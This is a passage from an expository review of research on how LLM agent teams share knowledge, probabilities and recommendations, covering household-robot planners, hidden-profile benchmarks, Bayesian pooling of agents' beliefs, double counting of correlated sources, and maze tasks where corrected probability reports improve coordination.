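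Szlatincsán and colleagues also gave the two Llama planners the position of every object at all times, far more than sharing would provide. Episodes were 43 per cent shorter for both planners than with neither channel, but the 70B model succeeded in 76.9 per cent of tasks, no more than with both channels on. Comparing each planner's best settings with and without full knowledge, wasted effort fell only from 58.5 to 54.8 per cent for the 8B model and from 36.5 to 31.5 per cent for the 70B. Two agents with the same correct knowledge of the house still went for the same objects. This would not happen in Pynadath and Tambe's ideal team, because the agents would have settled in advance who takes what.

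### When nobody records who saw what

Sharing object knowledge alone lowered the success rate of the weakest planner, Llama 8B, by 6.6 points, about three times the standard error of such a difference. Its episodes also became 17 per cent longer, and it wasted more effort than in any other condition.

Szlatincsán and colleagues put this down to a failure of attribution, since the merged entries don't show who saw or moved an object. Suppose the dining-room agent from the earlier example walks into the kitchen while its partner is working there. Four plates are added to its world graph, but it can't tell that the partner found them and is about to carry two of them to the table. Moving the plates looks like a job nobody has started, so both agents may go for them.

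Several results fit this explanation. Adding the partner view to the object knowledge raised the 8B model's success rate to 62.3 per cent, its best result without full knowledge of the house. Making it predict its partner's next action also helped in this one condition, perhaps because the guess partly replaced the missing information. Episodes shortened from 4,914 steps to 4,121, and wasted effort fell from 69.6 to 62.7 per cent. The 70B model also wasted more effort with untagged knowledge, though its success rate didn't fall. Gemini and DeepSeek wasted less, presumably because they could infer what the partner was doing from the changes alone.

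A longer list of objects may also overwhelm a small model, but this can't be the full explanation, because the 8B model had its highest success rate, 64.7 per cent, when it knew every object's position from the start. Those entries had no tags, which is also evidence against a simple version of the attribution account. Perhaps untagged knowledge does most harm when it arrives in bursts halfway through a task and the agent has to explain why its picture of the house has changed.

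Szlatincsán and colleagues did not directly compare tagged with untagged knowledge. The partner view shows what the partner is doing now as well as where the information came from, so a tag such as "seen by the robot" might solve only part of the problem. They still recommend tags as a precaution, which seems sensible because a tag adds only a few tokens to each entry.

### Predicting the partner's next action

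In this experiment, agents did worse when they had to guess each other's plans, as they might if they couldn't share them. Requiring a prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons across four planners and four sharing conditions, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The exception was the 8B model with untagged object knowledge, where the gain of 1.9 points was within the noise. If the comparisons were independent and prediction had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. Prediction also lowered success in all four comparisons where the Llama planners knew every object's position, so the agents' incomplete view of the house can't be the only cause.

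The predictions were mostly wrong under strict scoring, which counts only the partner's next action. The best planner named the right type of action 35 per cent of the time with partial knowledge of the house and 46 per cent with full knowledge. More lenient scoring gives figures of up to 56 per cent with partial knowledge, but it also accepts the action that the partner is already carrying out, so an agent can be marked correct for seeing its partner walking and answering "navigate", without predicting anything.

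Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the cup leaves the cup alone, and if the guess is wrong, nobody fetches it. In line with this, wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, with agents getting in each other's way less and leaving more undone. DeepSeek's success also fell less in the conditions where it predicted better, by 2.4 points with both channels compared with 7.1 with neither.

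The token limit and a longer prompt may also be causes. Each planner could write at most 250 tokens at a time, and with prediction switched on it had to reason about two agents within that limit. The prompt was longer because it also listed the partner's possible actions.

CoBel-World's agents seem to benefit from guessing their partner's plans, but they use the guesses to decide whether to send a message, and the partner's reply can correct a wrong guess. The PARTNR agents in this experiment had no way to check their guesses.

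### Where the ideal team and real teams part

The PARTNR exchange guarantees that every known object reaches the partner once the two agents meet. When language models have to do the sharing themselves, they often leave out what matters. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with a benchmark called HiddenBench, which borrows a design from social psychology. In one task, four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

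- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by combining all four private facts, which leaves the drive up to North Hill. If one agent doesn't share its fact, the information the others have favours the wrong place.

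Across 15 models and 65 tasks, teams chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The agents could use private facts once a teammate had mentioned them, but they tended to discuss what everyone already knew. In a trial on three of the tasks, groups of people chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion and 60.4 per cent with all the facts. The gap was larger for GPT-4.1, which scored 23.3 per cent after discussion and 73.3 per cent with all the facts.

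These tasks exaggerate the problem for ordinary teams, because their designers chose shared facts that mislead. They still show what happens when agents lack common knowledge of who can see what. Nobody told the agents that their information differed, so an agent had little reason to think the others didn't already know its own fact.

Teams do badly even when the shared facts are not designed to mislead. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of facts that settles the answer, so that removing any one leaves it open. They compared three arrangements. In the first, one model received all the facts. In the second, each fact went to a different agent, and a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time before deciding. The third matched the second, except that each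 agent had to find its fact in a stretch of source material.

Across 8 models and 12 collections of documents, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and hiding them in source material lowered it by another 19.9. The first figure covers everything that changes when a team replaces a single model, including the coordinator's choice of questions, so it reflects more than badly worded messages. On the financial problems, for instance, asking broader questions improved the sharing of evidence.

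The second figure concerns noticing the relevant information, a step that the theory skips because Pynadath and Tambe's agents start with an observation that is ready to send. One of the tax problems in TeamGym requires the agent to notice in an excerpt that a worker named George received $5,012. If the agent overlooks the payment, it can't report it, even if its messages are free and reliable. A PARTNR agent avoids this problem because the simulator identifies the objects for it.

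Reading too much can also hurt performance, as it did for the small model on ContextBench. The theorem relies on the fact that a perfect reasoner can ignore an irrelevant report and so loses nothing by receiving it. But on the tax problems, Park and colleagues found that teams made better final decisions when agents whose source material contained none of the needed facts sent no messages.

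## When can a belief replace the evidence behind it?

Teams fail when agents leave out facts, but a recipient can also do worse when it has to read too many. An agent could avoid both problems by weighing its own evidence and sending only its conclusion, as a probability. The team's resulting loss depends on how the agents' pieces of evidence relate to one another. Chu and Shen measured this loss on small artificial problems.

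### Three sensors and one inspection

In the monitoring task, a machine is initially equally likely to be faulty or fine. All three agents see the result of the same inspection, and each also reads a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. The sensors err independently, so given the machine's true state, one reading carries no information about the others.

Suppose the inspection, which is right 75 per cent of the time, finds a fault, and the sensors read faulty, faulty and fine. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Each "faulty" reading multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each "fine" reading by 3/7.

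| Agent | Private sensor | Odds of a fault | Probability it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty | 3 × 7/3 = 7 | 87.5% |
| 2 | Faulty | 3 × 7/3 = 7 | 87.5% |
| 3 | Fine | 3 × 3/7 = 9/7 | 56.25% |

Somebody who saw everything would calculate 3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7, which is a probability of 87.5 per cent. The team can reach the same answer from the three reports alone. Multiplying the reported odds brings in each sensor once, as it should, but it brings in the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds leaves it in once. For *n* agents, the rule is

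*O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_Sⁿ⁻¹*

where *Oᵢ* is agent *i*'s odds and *O_S* is the odds that the shared evidence gives on its own. Chu and Shen call this corrected Bayesian pooling. Here it gives 7 × 7 × 9/7 = 63, and 63/3² = 7.

Simpler methods give the wrong answer. Averaging the three reports gives 77 per cent, and an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme report, even when independent clues agree and should reinforce each other. Multiplying without the correction gives odds of 63 to 1, or 98 per cent, because it counts one inspection three times.

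Chu and Shen tested all 16 patterns of readings twice, once with an inspection that was right 75 per cent of the time and once with one that was right half the time. The language models reported probabilities, and a short program combined them. With Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, corrected pooling matched the exact answer in all 32 cases.

Each method's score was its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Log loss is 0 for a certain and correct answer, 0.693 for an answer of 50 per cent, and very large for a confident mistake. With the useless inspection, the two kinds of multiplication gave identical results and scored 0.482. With the 75 per cent inspection, corrected pooling improved to 0.398, while uncorrected multiplication worsened to 0.638 because of double counting.

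A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, got 8 of its 96 private reports wrong. Its pooled score over all 32 cases was 0.483, while the best possible score was 0.440.

Sending beliefs didn't reduce communication here. The three probabilities took 33.6 tokens on average and the three readings took 24, because a reading of "faulty" or "fine" is already as short as its summary. The pooled version also needed four calls to the model (one for each agent and one to judge the inspection alone), while a reader with all the facts needed one. Reporting beliefs makes more sense when the evidence is long, private or hard to describe.

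### Three agents who all say 70 per cent

The multiplication rule predates language models. *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) gave a simple multiplicative rule for combining several experts' judgments. *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (Bordley, 1982) derived one from axioms about how a group should combine its members' assessments.

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008, revised 2010) shows that if members' private information is independent, the group needs only the probability each member assigned before their private evidence and the one they assign now. The evidence itself cancels out of the calculation, which is useful because evidence can be hard to pass on, as when a juror has noticed something in a defendant's expression.

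Dietrich's opening puzzle shows why the earlier probability matters. Everyone in a group gives a hypothesis a probability of 70 per cent. Should the group's answer also be 70? Suppose three agents each say that the forks are in a kitchen drawer with a probability of 70 per cent:

| Probability from shared knowledge alone | What each agent's private evidence did | Correct group answer |
|---|---|---|
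| 50% | Raised it to 70% | 93% |
| 70% | Nothing | 70% |
| 90% | Lowered it to 70% | 14% |

In the last row, three agents have independently found reasons to doubt that the forks are in the drawer, so the group should doubt it far more than any one of them does. But the messages are the same in all three rows, so a method that uses only the current probabilities, such as averaging, gives the same answer for each.

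Dietrich considers averaging more suitable when people have the same information but interpret it differently. Two LLM agents that have read the same file and reached different conclusions are in that position, and multiplying their odds would make no sense.

Dietrich's result also suggests that it is better for agents to report how much their private evidence changed the odds than to report the resulting odds. In the monitoring example, the three agents would send "times 7/3", "times 7/3" and "times 3/7", and the recipient would multiply its odds from the inspection by each of these, without any correction. This works even if the agents started from different probabilities, although the team still has to agree on its own starting probability.

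The difficulty is that an agent has to know which of its evidence is private. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) raises a similar objection to a multiplicative rule, which gives decision makers no way to express how their own assessment depends on the expert's. The rule was meant to spare them that task, but they have to do it anyway to calibrate the expert properly.

### Two connectors

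Probabilities can also be worthless, even when every agent reports them perfectly. Chu and Shen's connector example is such a case: the agent that knows which type the customer ordered and the agent that knows which type arrived both report 50 per cent, whatever they have seen. (The same thing happens in Chu and Shen's lookup task, where one agent holds a table and another knows which entry matters.)

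Pooling requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given whether the connectors match. Here they are not, because if the connectors match, an agent that learns the customer ordered type A can infer that type A arrived.

Chu and Shen's main compatibility task adds two more requirements. An order specifies a connector, a capacity and a temperature rating, each with two possible values. The product must have the same connector and at least the required capacity and rating. Chu and Shen used four of the 64 combinations for development and tested the other 60. Corrected pooling answered 44 of the 60 correctly with each of Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a reader instead, all three models answered all 60 correctly. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the 16 errors with each came from the format of the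 message.

Forty-four out of 60 is less impressive than it sounds, because only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible and always answering "incompatible" would be right in the other 46. Corrected pooling is also right in 46, and no other way of combining the two exact percentages can do better. The agent with the order reports 50 per cent if the order makes no special demands, and halves that for each demand for a high capacity or temperature rating, so its report reflects how demanding the order is but not which connector it needs.

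Continuing to exchange probabilities would not help the connector agents, because they agree on 50 per cent immediately and stay there. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities and take turns announcing their updated ones. The two always end up agreeing, but not always on the answer they would have reached by exchanging their information.

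However, such cases are rare. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that, with probability 1, the exchange reaches the right answer in one step. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains this with dice. Two people each roll a die in secret and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. With fair dice, both say one in six whatever they rolled. But if the faces have slightly unequal chances, from 16.4 per cent for a one to 17.0 per cent for a six, somebody who announces "17.0 per cent" reveals that they rolled a six.

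LLM agents can't rely on this. The number works as a code for the observation, so the sender has to give it exactly and the recipient has to know the code. If an agent rounds it to "about 17 per cent", the observation can't be recovered. Corrected pooling doesn't decode the number either, and would turn two reports of 17.0 per cent into 17.3 per cent even though the dice are certain to match.

### Measuring what a belief leaves out

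Chu and Shen define reporting loss as the information that the team loses even if every agent reports its probability perfectly:

*Δ_P = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U)*

*R\*(U)* is the lowest expected log loss achievable with the shared evidence and all the private observations. *R\*(P\*)* is the lowest achievable with the shared evidence and the agents' exact probabilities. Since both terms assume perfect reasoning, they differ only because of what the reports leave out. The difference equals the amount of information about the answer that the observations would still give somebody who already had the reports.

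Reporting loss is 0 in the monitoring task and 0.693 nats in the simple connector example, where the reports leave the recipient 50 per cent sure of the answer but the facts would make it certain. That is the highest possible loss for a yes-or-no question. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

To find out whether the quantity predicts what happens to real agents, Chu and Shen designed a sensor-parity task that mixes the two situations. Each of two agents has a noisy sensor reading about a machine and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the bits match is a further clue to the machine's state, but one bit alone reveals nothing. An agent's probability can therefore reflect its sensor but not the code. By changing the reliability of the sensors and the code, Chu and Shen produced nine settings with different reporting losses. They then measured how much worse corrected pooling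 did than a reader with all the facts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the results in nats were:

| Sensor reliability | How often the code misleads | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 80% | 23% | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| 65% | 10% | 0.306 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.393 | 0.393 |
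| 50% | 0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The predicted and measured losses never differ by more than 0.020. A perfect reader with all the facts would be equally uncertain in the rows for 80, 65 and 50 per cent sensors with a misleading code, yet the loss from pooling ranges from 0.07 to 0.39, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't explain the loss. The loss grows as more of the useful evidence moves from the sensors into the code.

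Qwen3.5-9B didn't follow the prediction nearly as well. When it had all the facts, it gave an invalid answer in 19 of 288 cases, usually because its stated answer contradicted its stated probability. If those count as failures, the pooled probabilities did better than the facts in six of the nine settings. Reporting loss describes what a competent reader would lose by getting probabilities instead of facts, but a weaker reader may lose more by having to work with the facts.

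### Evidence that only some agents share

Corrected pooling assumes that each piece of evidence is either private to one agent or known to all of them. Dietrich points out that groups of three or more often have evidence that some but not all members have seen. In the monitoring example, suppose that only agents 1 and 2 saw the inspection. Agent 3, with only a "fine" reading, now reports odds of 3/7. The right answer is still 87.5 per cent. Multiplying the three reports gives odds of 7 × 7 × 3/7 = 21, or 95 per cent, because the inspection counts twice. Dividing by 3², as if all three agents had seen it, gives 70 per cent. The recipient should divide by 3 once, but it can only know this if it knows who saw the inspection.

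Dietrich offers two remedies. The agents can share the overlapping evidence with everyone and then pool their probabilities as before. Alternatively, each subgroup with evidence in common can submit a joint opinion, and a longer formula combines these opinions. A team of ten could need as many as 1,023 of them, so sharing the evidence is probably simpler for LLM agents.

Agents on a team often rely on the same evidence, for example when a coordinator sends one document to several of them. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two sets of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In the first set, one analyst has studied the firm's accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers. In the second, all three have read the same credit-rating report. The two sets may send similar messages, but only the first has three separate pieces of evidence.

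Bara proves that no method that looks only at the reports can reliably tell these cases apart, and measures the harm using LLM agents that read synthetic documents. When one agent reported on a document, the range given contained the true value 94 per cent of the time. When 32 agents reported on the same document and a program combined their reports as if they were independent, that fell to 26 per cent. The agents tended to misread a document in the same way, with a correlation of 0.72 between their errors. If the errors are normally distributed, 32 readers with that correlation give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

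Filtering out similar reports didn't solve the problem. Rewording the reports changed a filter's estimate of the number of separate sources by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number changed it by only 0.04.

A common remedy is to tell the recipient to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on problems with two sources and three reports from each. Every report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt gave the exact degree of dependence between reports from the same source. A dependence of 0 means that the reports err independently, and 1 means that the second and third merely repeat the first. The table shows how much weight three agreeing reports from one source deserve, measured in independent reports, and how the instruction changed the models' average squared error:

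| | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 without the instruction | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Effect of the instruction on Haiku's error | +0.030 | +0.007 | −0.010 | −0.030 |
| Effect on Claude Opus 5.5's error | +0.044 | +0.023 | +0.012 | 0 |

Haiku counted too much evidence at every level, so the instruction helped it when the reports were close to copies. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always gave the exact answer without the instruction. Following it made them discard real evidence, so their answers got worse.

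These strong results depended on the prompt describing the sources precisely. When it described the dependence only in words, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Under full disclosure, both models did so in all 998. A recipient in a working agent team will rarely have a precise figure for that dependence. A tag naming the source is more realistic, but not every model uses it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models accepted far more false claims after reading three reports than after one, and they ignored a note that the reports all reprinted the same story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account.

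### A rule of thumb and its exceptions

An agent can send a probability in place of its evidence if that evidence would point the same way, and just as strongly, whatever its teammates had seen. A sensor reading meets this condition, but a connector type does not, because "type A" raises the probability if type A arrived and lowers it otherwise. A document that a teammate has already read doesn't meet it either, since the second reading adds little or nothing.

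The test rules out sending only beliefs in some ordinary household cases. Suppose the forks are equally likely to be in any of four kitchen drawers or in the sideboard. One agent has found the first two drawers empty, and the other has found the last two empty. Both truthfully report a 67 per cent chance that the forks are in the kitchen. Corrected pooling gives 50 per cent, but the forks must be in the sideboard. If each agent had said which drawers it had opened, both would have known this.

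Some circumstances justify departing from the rule:

- The evidence may be too long or too private to send. A probability is then better than silence, even if some information is lost.
- The recipient may be too weak to use the facts, as Qwen3.5-9B sometimes was. A capable sender or a small program can do the reasoning instead.
- The sender's probabilities may be unreliable, which is a reason to send the evidence even if an exact probability would be enough.
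- The question may change. A probability that the machine is faulty is no help in deciding which part to replace, while the reading that led to it might be. An agent that reports a belief should therefore keep the evidence, so that a teammate can ask for it.

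## Is it better to report confidence or to recommend an action?

A recommended action leaves out the sender's evidence and confidence. Shi and colleagues studied how much this hurts a team's performance. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, hold different parts of the information and take turns sending messages for a fixed number of rounds. Each message is either one recommended action or a probability for every available action. The team then takes the action that the last speaker rates highest.

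Their first example is a small abstract case, which I have recast in a household setting. Two doors lead from the kitchen to the dining room. The agents should carry the plates through one of them unless both are locked, in which case they should go through the garden. Both doors are locked 20 per cent of the time, and the other three combinations of locked and unlocked are equally likely. Alice has tried one door and Bob the other.

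If Alice's door is open, the kitchen route certainly works. If it is locked, Bob's door is still open 57 per cent of the time, so the kitchen route remains the better choice. Alice therefore recommends it either way, as does Bob, and one time in five the team finds both doors locked. If Alice instead reports 57 per cent confidence in the kitchen route, Bob can infer that her door is locked and send the team through the garden when his is locked too. Telling him that her door is locked would work equally well.

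### One new fact per round

In a longer conversation, the same loss can stop the exchange of information altogether. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task they call chained parity, which stands for reasoning where each step builds on the one before. There is a row of hidden signs *b₁*, *b₂*, *b₃* and so on, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the odd-numbered signs and Bob the even-numbered ones. They must choose between action 1 and action 0, and the probability that action 1 is right is

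*½ + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K*

Here *S_j* is the product of the first *j* signs, and the weights *α* are positive and sum to less than ½. Every term from the second product onwards depends on signs from both agents, so neither can work out the probability alone.

Suppose there are three signs, +1, −1 and +1, with weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The products are +1, −1 and −1, so the probability is 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, and action 0 is slightly better. If the agents exchange probabilities, the conversation runs as follows:

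1. Alice knows that *b₁* is +1. Every later product includes Bob's *b₂*, which could equally well be plus or minus, so those terms average out to zero. She reports 0.70.
2. Bob knows that Alice's first report had to be 0.70 or 0.30, so 0.70 tells him that *b₁* is +1. His own sign is −1, which makes *S₂* −1. The third product depends on a sign he can't see and averages out. He reports 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.
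3. Alice knows that Bob had to report 0.85 or 0.55, so 0.55 tells her that *S₂* is −1. Her second sign is +1, which makes *S₃* −1. She reports 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

The same argument works for a chain of any length. The next speaker can work out all the products so far from the latest report and multiplies in one more sign, while the later terms average to zero, so the reported number moves up or down by exactly the next weight. The team's expected squared error exceeds what full information would leave by the sum of the squares of the unused weights. In this example, this excess falls from 0.0325 after the first report to 0.01 after the second and zero after the third.

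If the agents send recommendations instead, they get stuck:

| Round | Speaker | Probability reported | Speaker's private probability when only actions are exchanged | Action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |

Bob would recommend action 1 whether his private probability was 0.55 or 0.85, so his recommendation doesn't reveal his sign. Alice learns nothing from it, and more rounds would only repeat the same message. This happens whenever the first weight is larger than the second. If the second were larger, Bob's recommendation would change with his sign and reveal it.

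With these weights, the agents that exchange actions choose the worse action in a quarter of all cases. The loss in accuracy is small, because in those cases the better action is right 55 per cent of the time and the worse one 45 per cent. Averaged over all eight combinations of signs, the team is right 72.5 per cent of the time when the agents exchange probabilities and 70 per cent when they exchange recommendations.

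Shi and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers (the type of neural network behind LLMs) on a version with 30 signs. Over five rounds, the networks that sent probabilities followed the predicted curve, while those that sent actions stopped improving.

The proof needs every product to have a weight of its own. If *α₁* were zero, Alice would report 0.50 whatever she saw, Bob would do the same, and the exchange would never start. The agents in the connector example are stuck for the same reason. The reports must also be precise. Shi and colleagues suggest weights that halve at each step, starting from 0.25. The tenth report then differs from the ninth by about 0.0005, which an agent that rounds to whole percentages can't express.

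### Agreement and accuracy

In the three-sign example, the agents that exchange recommendations agree from the start, but on the wrong action. Researchers have studied the link between agreement and accuracy for fifty years. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start from the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their current probabilities must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that the reasoners can reach this point by taking turns announcing their probabilities.

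LLM agents are not ideal reasoners, and nothing guarantees that they start from the same probabilities. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced these assumptions with a weaker one about the agents' track records. An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. When it gives an action 70 per cent, the action should be correct about 70 per cent of the time. Conversation calibration is stricter, because the match must also hold among the occasions on which the partner had just reported one particular number. In Shi and colleagues' notation, the report *p̂ₖ* in round *k* must satisfy

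*Pr(a\* = a | p̂ₖ, p̂ₖ₋₁) = p̂ₖ(a)*

for every action *a*, where *a\** is the correct action.

Suppose Bob says an action is 70 per cent likely to be correct on 200 occasions, and it is correct on 140 of them. On 100 of those occasions Alice had just said 90 per cent, and the action was correct 85 times. On the other 100 she had said 40 per cent, and it was correct 55 times. Bob is calibrated but not conversation-calibrated, because he gave too little weight to what Alice said.

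Neither condition requires an agent to use all its evidence. For example, an agent that always reports the long-run average is calibrated but tells its partner nothing about the case at hand. Chu and Shen point out that pooling independent evidence has a stricter requirement, that each agent report the exact probability its evidence implies.

Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that two conversation-calibrated agents come within *ε* of each other after at most 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds, on all but a fraction *δ* of a long series of problems. Getting within 0.1 on 90 per cent of problems could therefore take up to 1,000 rounds in the worst case, whereas LLM agents usually have only a handful. The researchers also prove that agents can reach agreement by exchanging only recommended actions, stopping when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The corresponding limit is 1/(*εδ*),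 or 100 rounds.

They are not always enough to reach the right answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which agreement leads to accuracy. Roughly, whenever the pooled information would beat a constant guess, at least one party's own information must also beat it, if only slightly. The next speaker in the chained-parity task can always make such an improvement, while the connector agents never can.

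### Overconfidence and deference

The chain also depends on honest, exact reports, and language models have known biases. One is overconfidence. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) describes four populations of LLM agents, all of which had higher average confidence than accuracy before the agents had exchanged anything. The researchers had picked statements likely to cause disagreement, so the questions were harder than usual. Another bias is sycophancy, the tendency to drift towards whatever the last speaker said.

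Shi and colleagues combine the two in one formula. If the agent's true probability is *pₖ* and the previous speaker reported *pₖ₋₁*, the agent reports

*p̂ₖ = ½ + c(pₖ − ½) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − ½)*

A value of *c* above 1 exaggerates the agent's own view and a value below 1 plays it down. *λ* measures how strongly the agent defers. An unbiased agent has *c* = 1 and *λ* = 0.

Suppose that in the three-sign example Bob halves the weight of his own view and adds all of Alice's, so *c* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1. His true probability is 0.55 and Alice has just said 0.70, so he reports 0.50 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.725. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85. Because 0.85 is nearer, she concludes that Bob's sign is +1. She then adds her own 0.10 and reports 0.95, when the right answer is 0.45.

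A smaller bias may do no harm. If Bob were overconfident with *c* = 1.3, he would report 0.565 and Alice would still read it as 0.55. She misreads his report when the bias moves it past the midpoint between the two values she considers possible.

A separate program can often undo the bias. It trains on past exchanges where the correct action is known, and learns to predict that action from the raw report and the report before it. In the example, it would subtract Alice's 0.20 from Bob's lean of 0.225 and double the remainder, which gives a lean of 0.05, or a probability of 0.55. It doesn't need to be given *c* or *λ*. Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, this post-hoc correction recovers the exact probability for any *λ* and any *c* above zero. If *c* is zero, Bob is only echoing Alice, so his own probability can't be recovered.

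The program can remove confidence errors using the raw report alone, but it generally can't remove deference this way, because the effect of deference depends on what the previous speaker said.

### Solving a maze with half a map each

Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on a maze task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Each maze is a 6 × 6 grid of path and wall cells. Two agents each receive a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. In the original study, the agents had to agree on each move before making it and could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns.

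Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. Half of them solved the mazes almost perfectly when they worked alone and saw everything, but virtually all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Some pairs never settled how to refer to a cell. In one conversation between two grok-3 agents, the first wrote coordinates as row and column and the second read them as column and row. The opening message mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o3 tended to start by spelling out a coordinate scheme, and when it worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. (A score of 1 means reaching the goal, with partial credit for getting closer.)

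Shi and colleagues narrowed the task. Every maze has one correct route from the top left corner to the bottom right, which takes at least ten moves. The agents exchange four rounds of messages before each move, and one wrong move ends the maze.

They first trained small transformers on two million examples, starting with a fresh network in every round so that any improvement between rounds had to come through the messages. Success rose steadily over the four rounds when the networks exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. In one published example, the first network gave 49 per cent to moving right and 39 per cent to moving down, the correct move. The second network, which could see different cells, gave 89 per cent to down, and the first then raised its own figure for down to 99 per cent. If the first network could only have recommended a move, its message would have been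 "right", with no sign that it rated down almost as likely.

The researchers then distorted the probabilities with the formula above. Success fell sharply and kept falling with every round. When only confidence was biased, a correction based on the current report recovered a substantial part of the loss. When they added deference, a correction that also used the previous report recovered nearly all of the loss.

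### Language models in the maze

The tests on ready-made LLMs covered four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini), with 30 mazes and 10 runs of each. Shi and colleagues compared five kinds of message, though they tried the last two on only GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano:

| Message | What the recipient reads | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | One letter for down, right, up or left | The baseline |
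| Spoken probabilities | Four numbers that the partner wrote | About the same as the baseline or worse for three models, slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini |
| Corrected probabilities | The four numbers after a small neural network has adjusted them | At least twice as many as with spoken probabilities after four rounds, for all four models |
| Sampled probabilities | How often the partner chose each move in ten separate attempts | Close to corrected probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, no better than spoken ones for GPT-5.4-nano |
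| Full response | Everything the partner wrote, including any visible reasoning | Almost none |

Asking a model for its confidence was therefore not enough. The probabilities helped only after the small network, trained on 100 other mazes, adjusted them. The measured calibration error also fell for all four models. Sampling takes ten model calls per message, while the correction needs one. Sampling also didn't guarantee good probabilities. When most but not all of GPT-5.4-nano's ten attempts agreed, the majority move was right much less often than the level of agreement suggested.

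A modest gain in accuracy on each move is enough to double the success rate, because a maze takes ten or more correct moves in a row. If errors were independent, a team that got 80 per cent of its moves right would solve 11 per cent of ten-move mazes, and a team that got 86 per cent right would solve 22 per cent. The improved success rates were still far below those of the small trained transformers.

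It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better communication. Every route runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97 per cent of the time. A correction program can learn this and discourage the other two moves. To test for this, Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced a model's report with 50 per cent down and 50 per cent right whenever its top choice was up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, so it had learned something more. Shi and colleagues report this check for only those two models.

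The correction applies to every report, including the last one, and the team takes the move that the last report rates highest. The correction could therefore raise the success rate by improving the final choice, even if the earlier messages had no effect. To separate the two effects, one could correct only the last report and see how much of the gain remained.

The correction also needs past cases with known correct answers, from the same task and model. These are easy to get for generated mazes, but a team of coding agents rarely has a record of which of its past decisions were correct, and it would need a new one each time the developers changed the model.

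### Why sending everything failed, and what nobody tried

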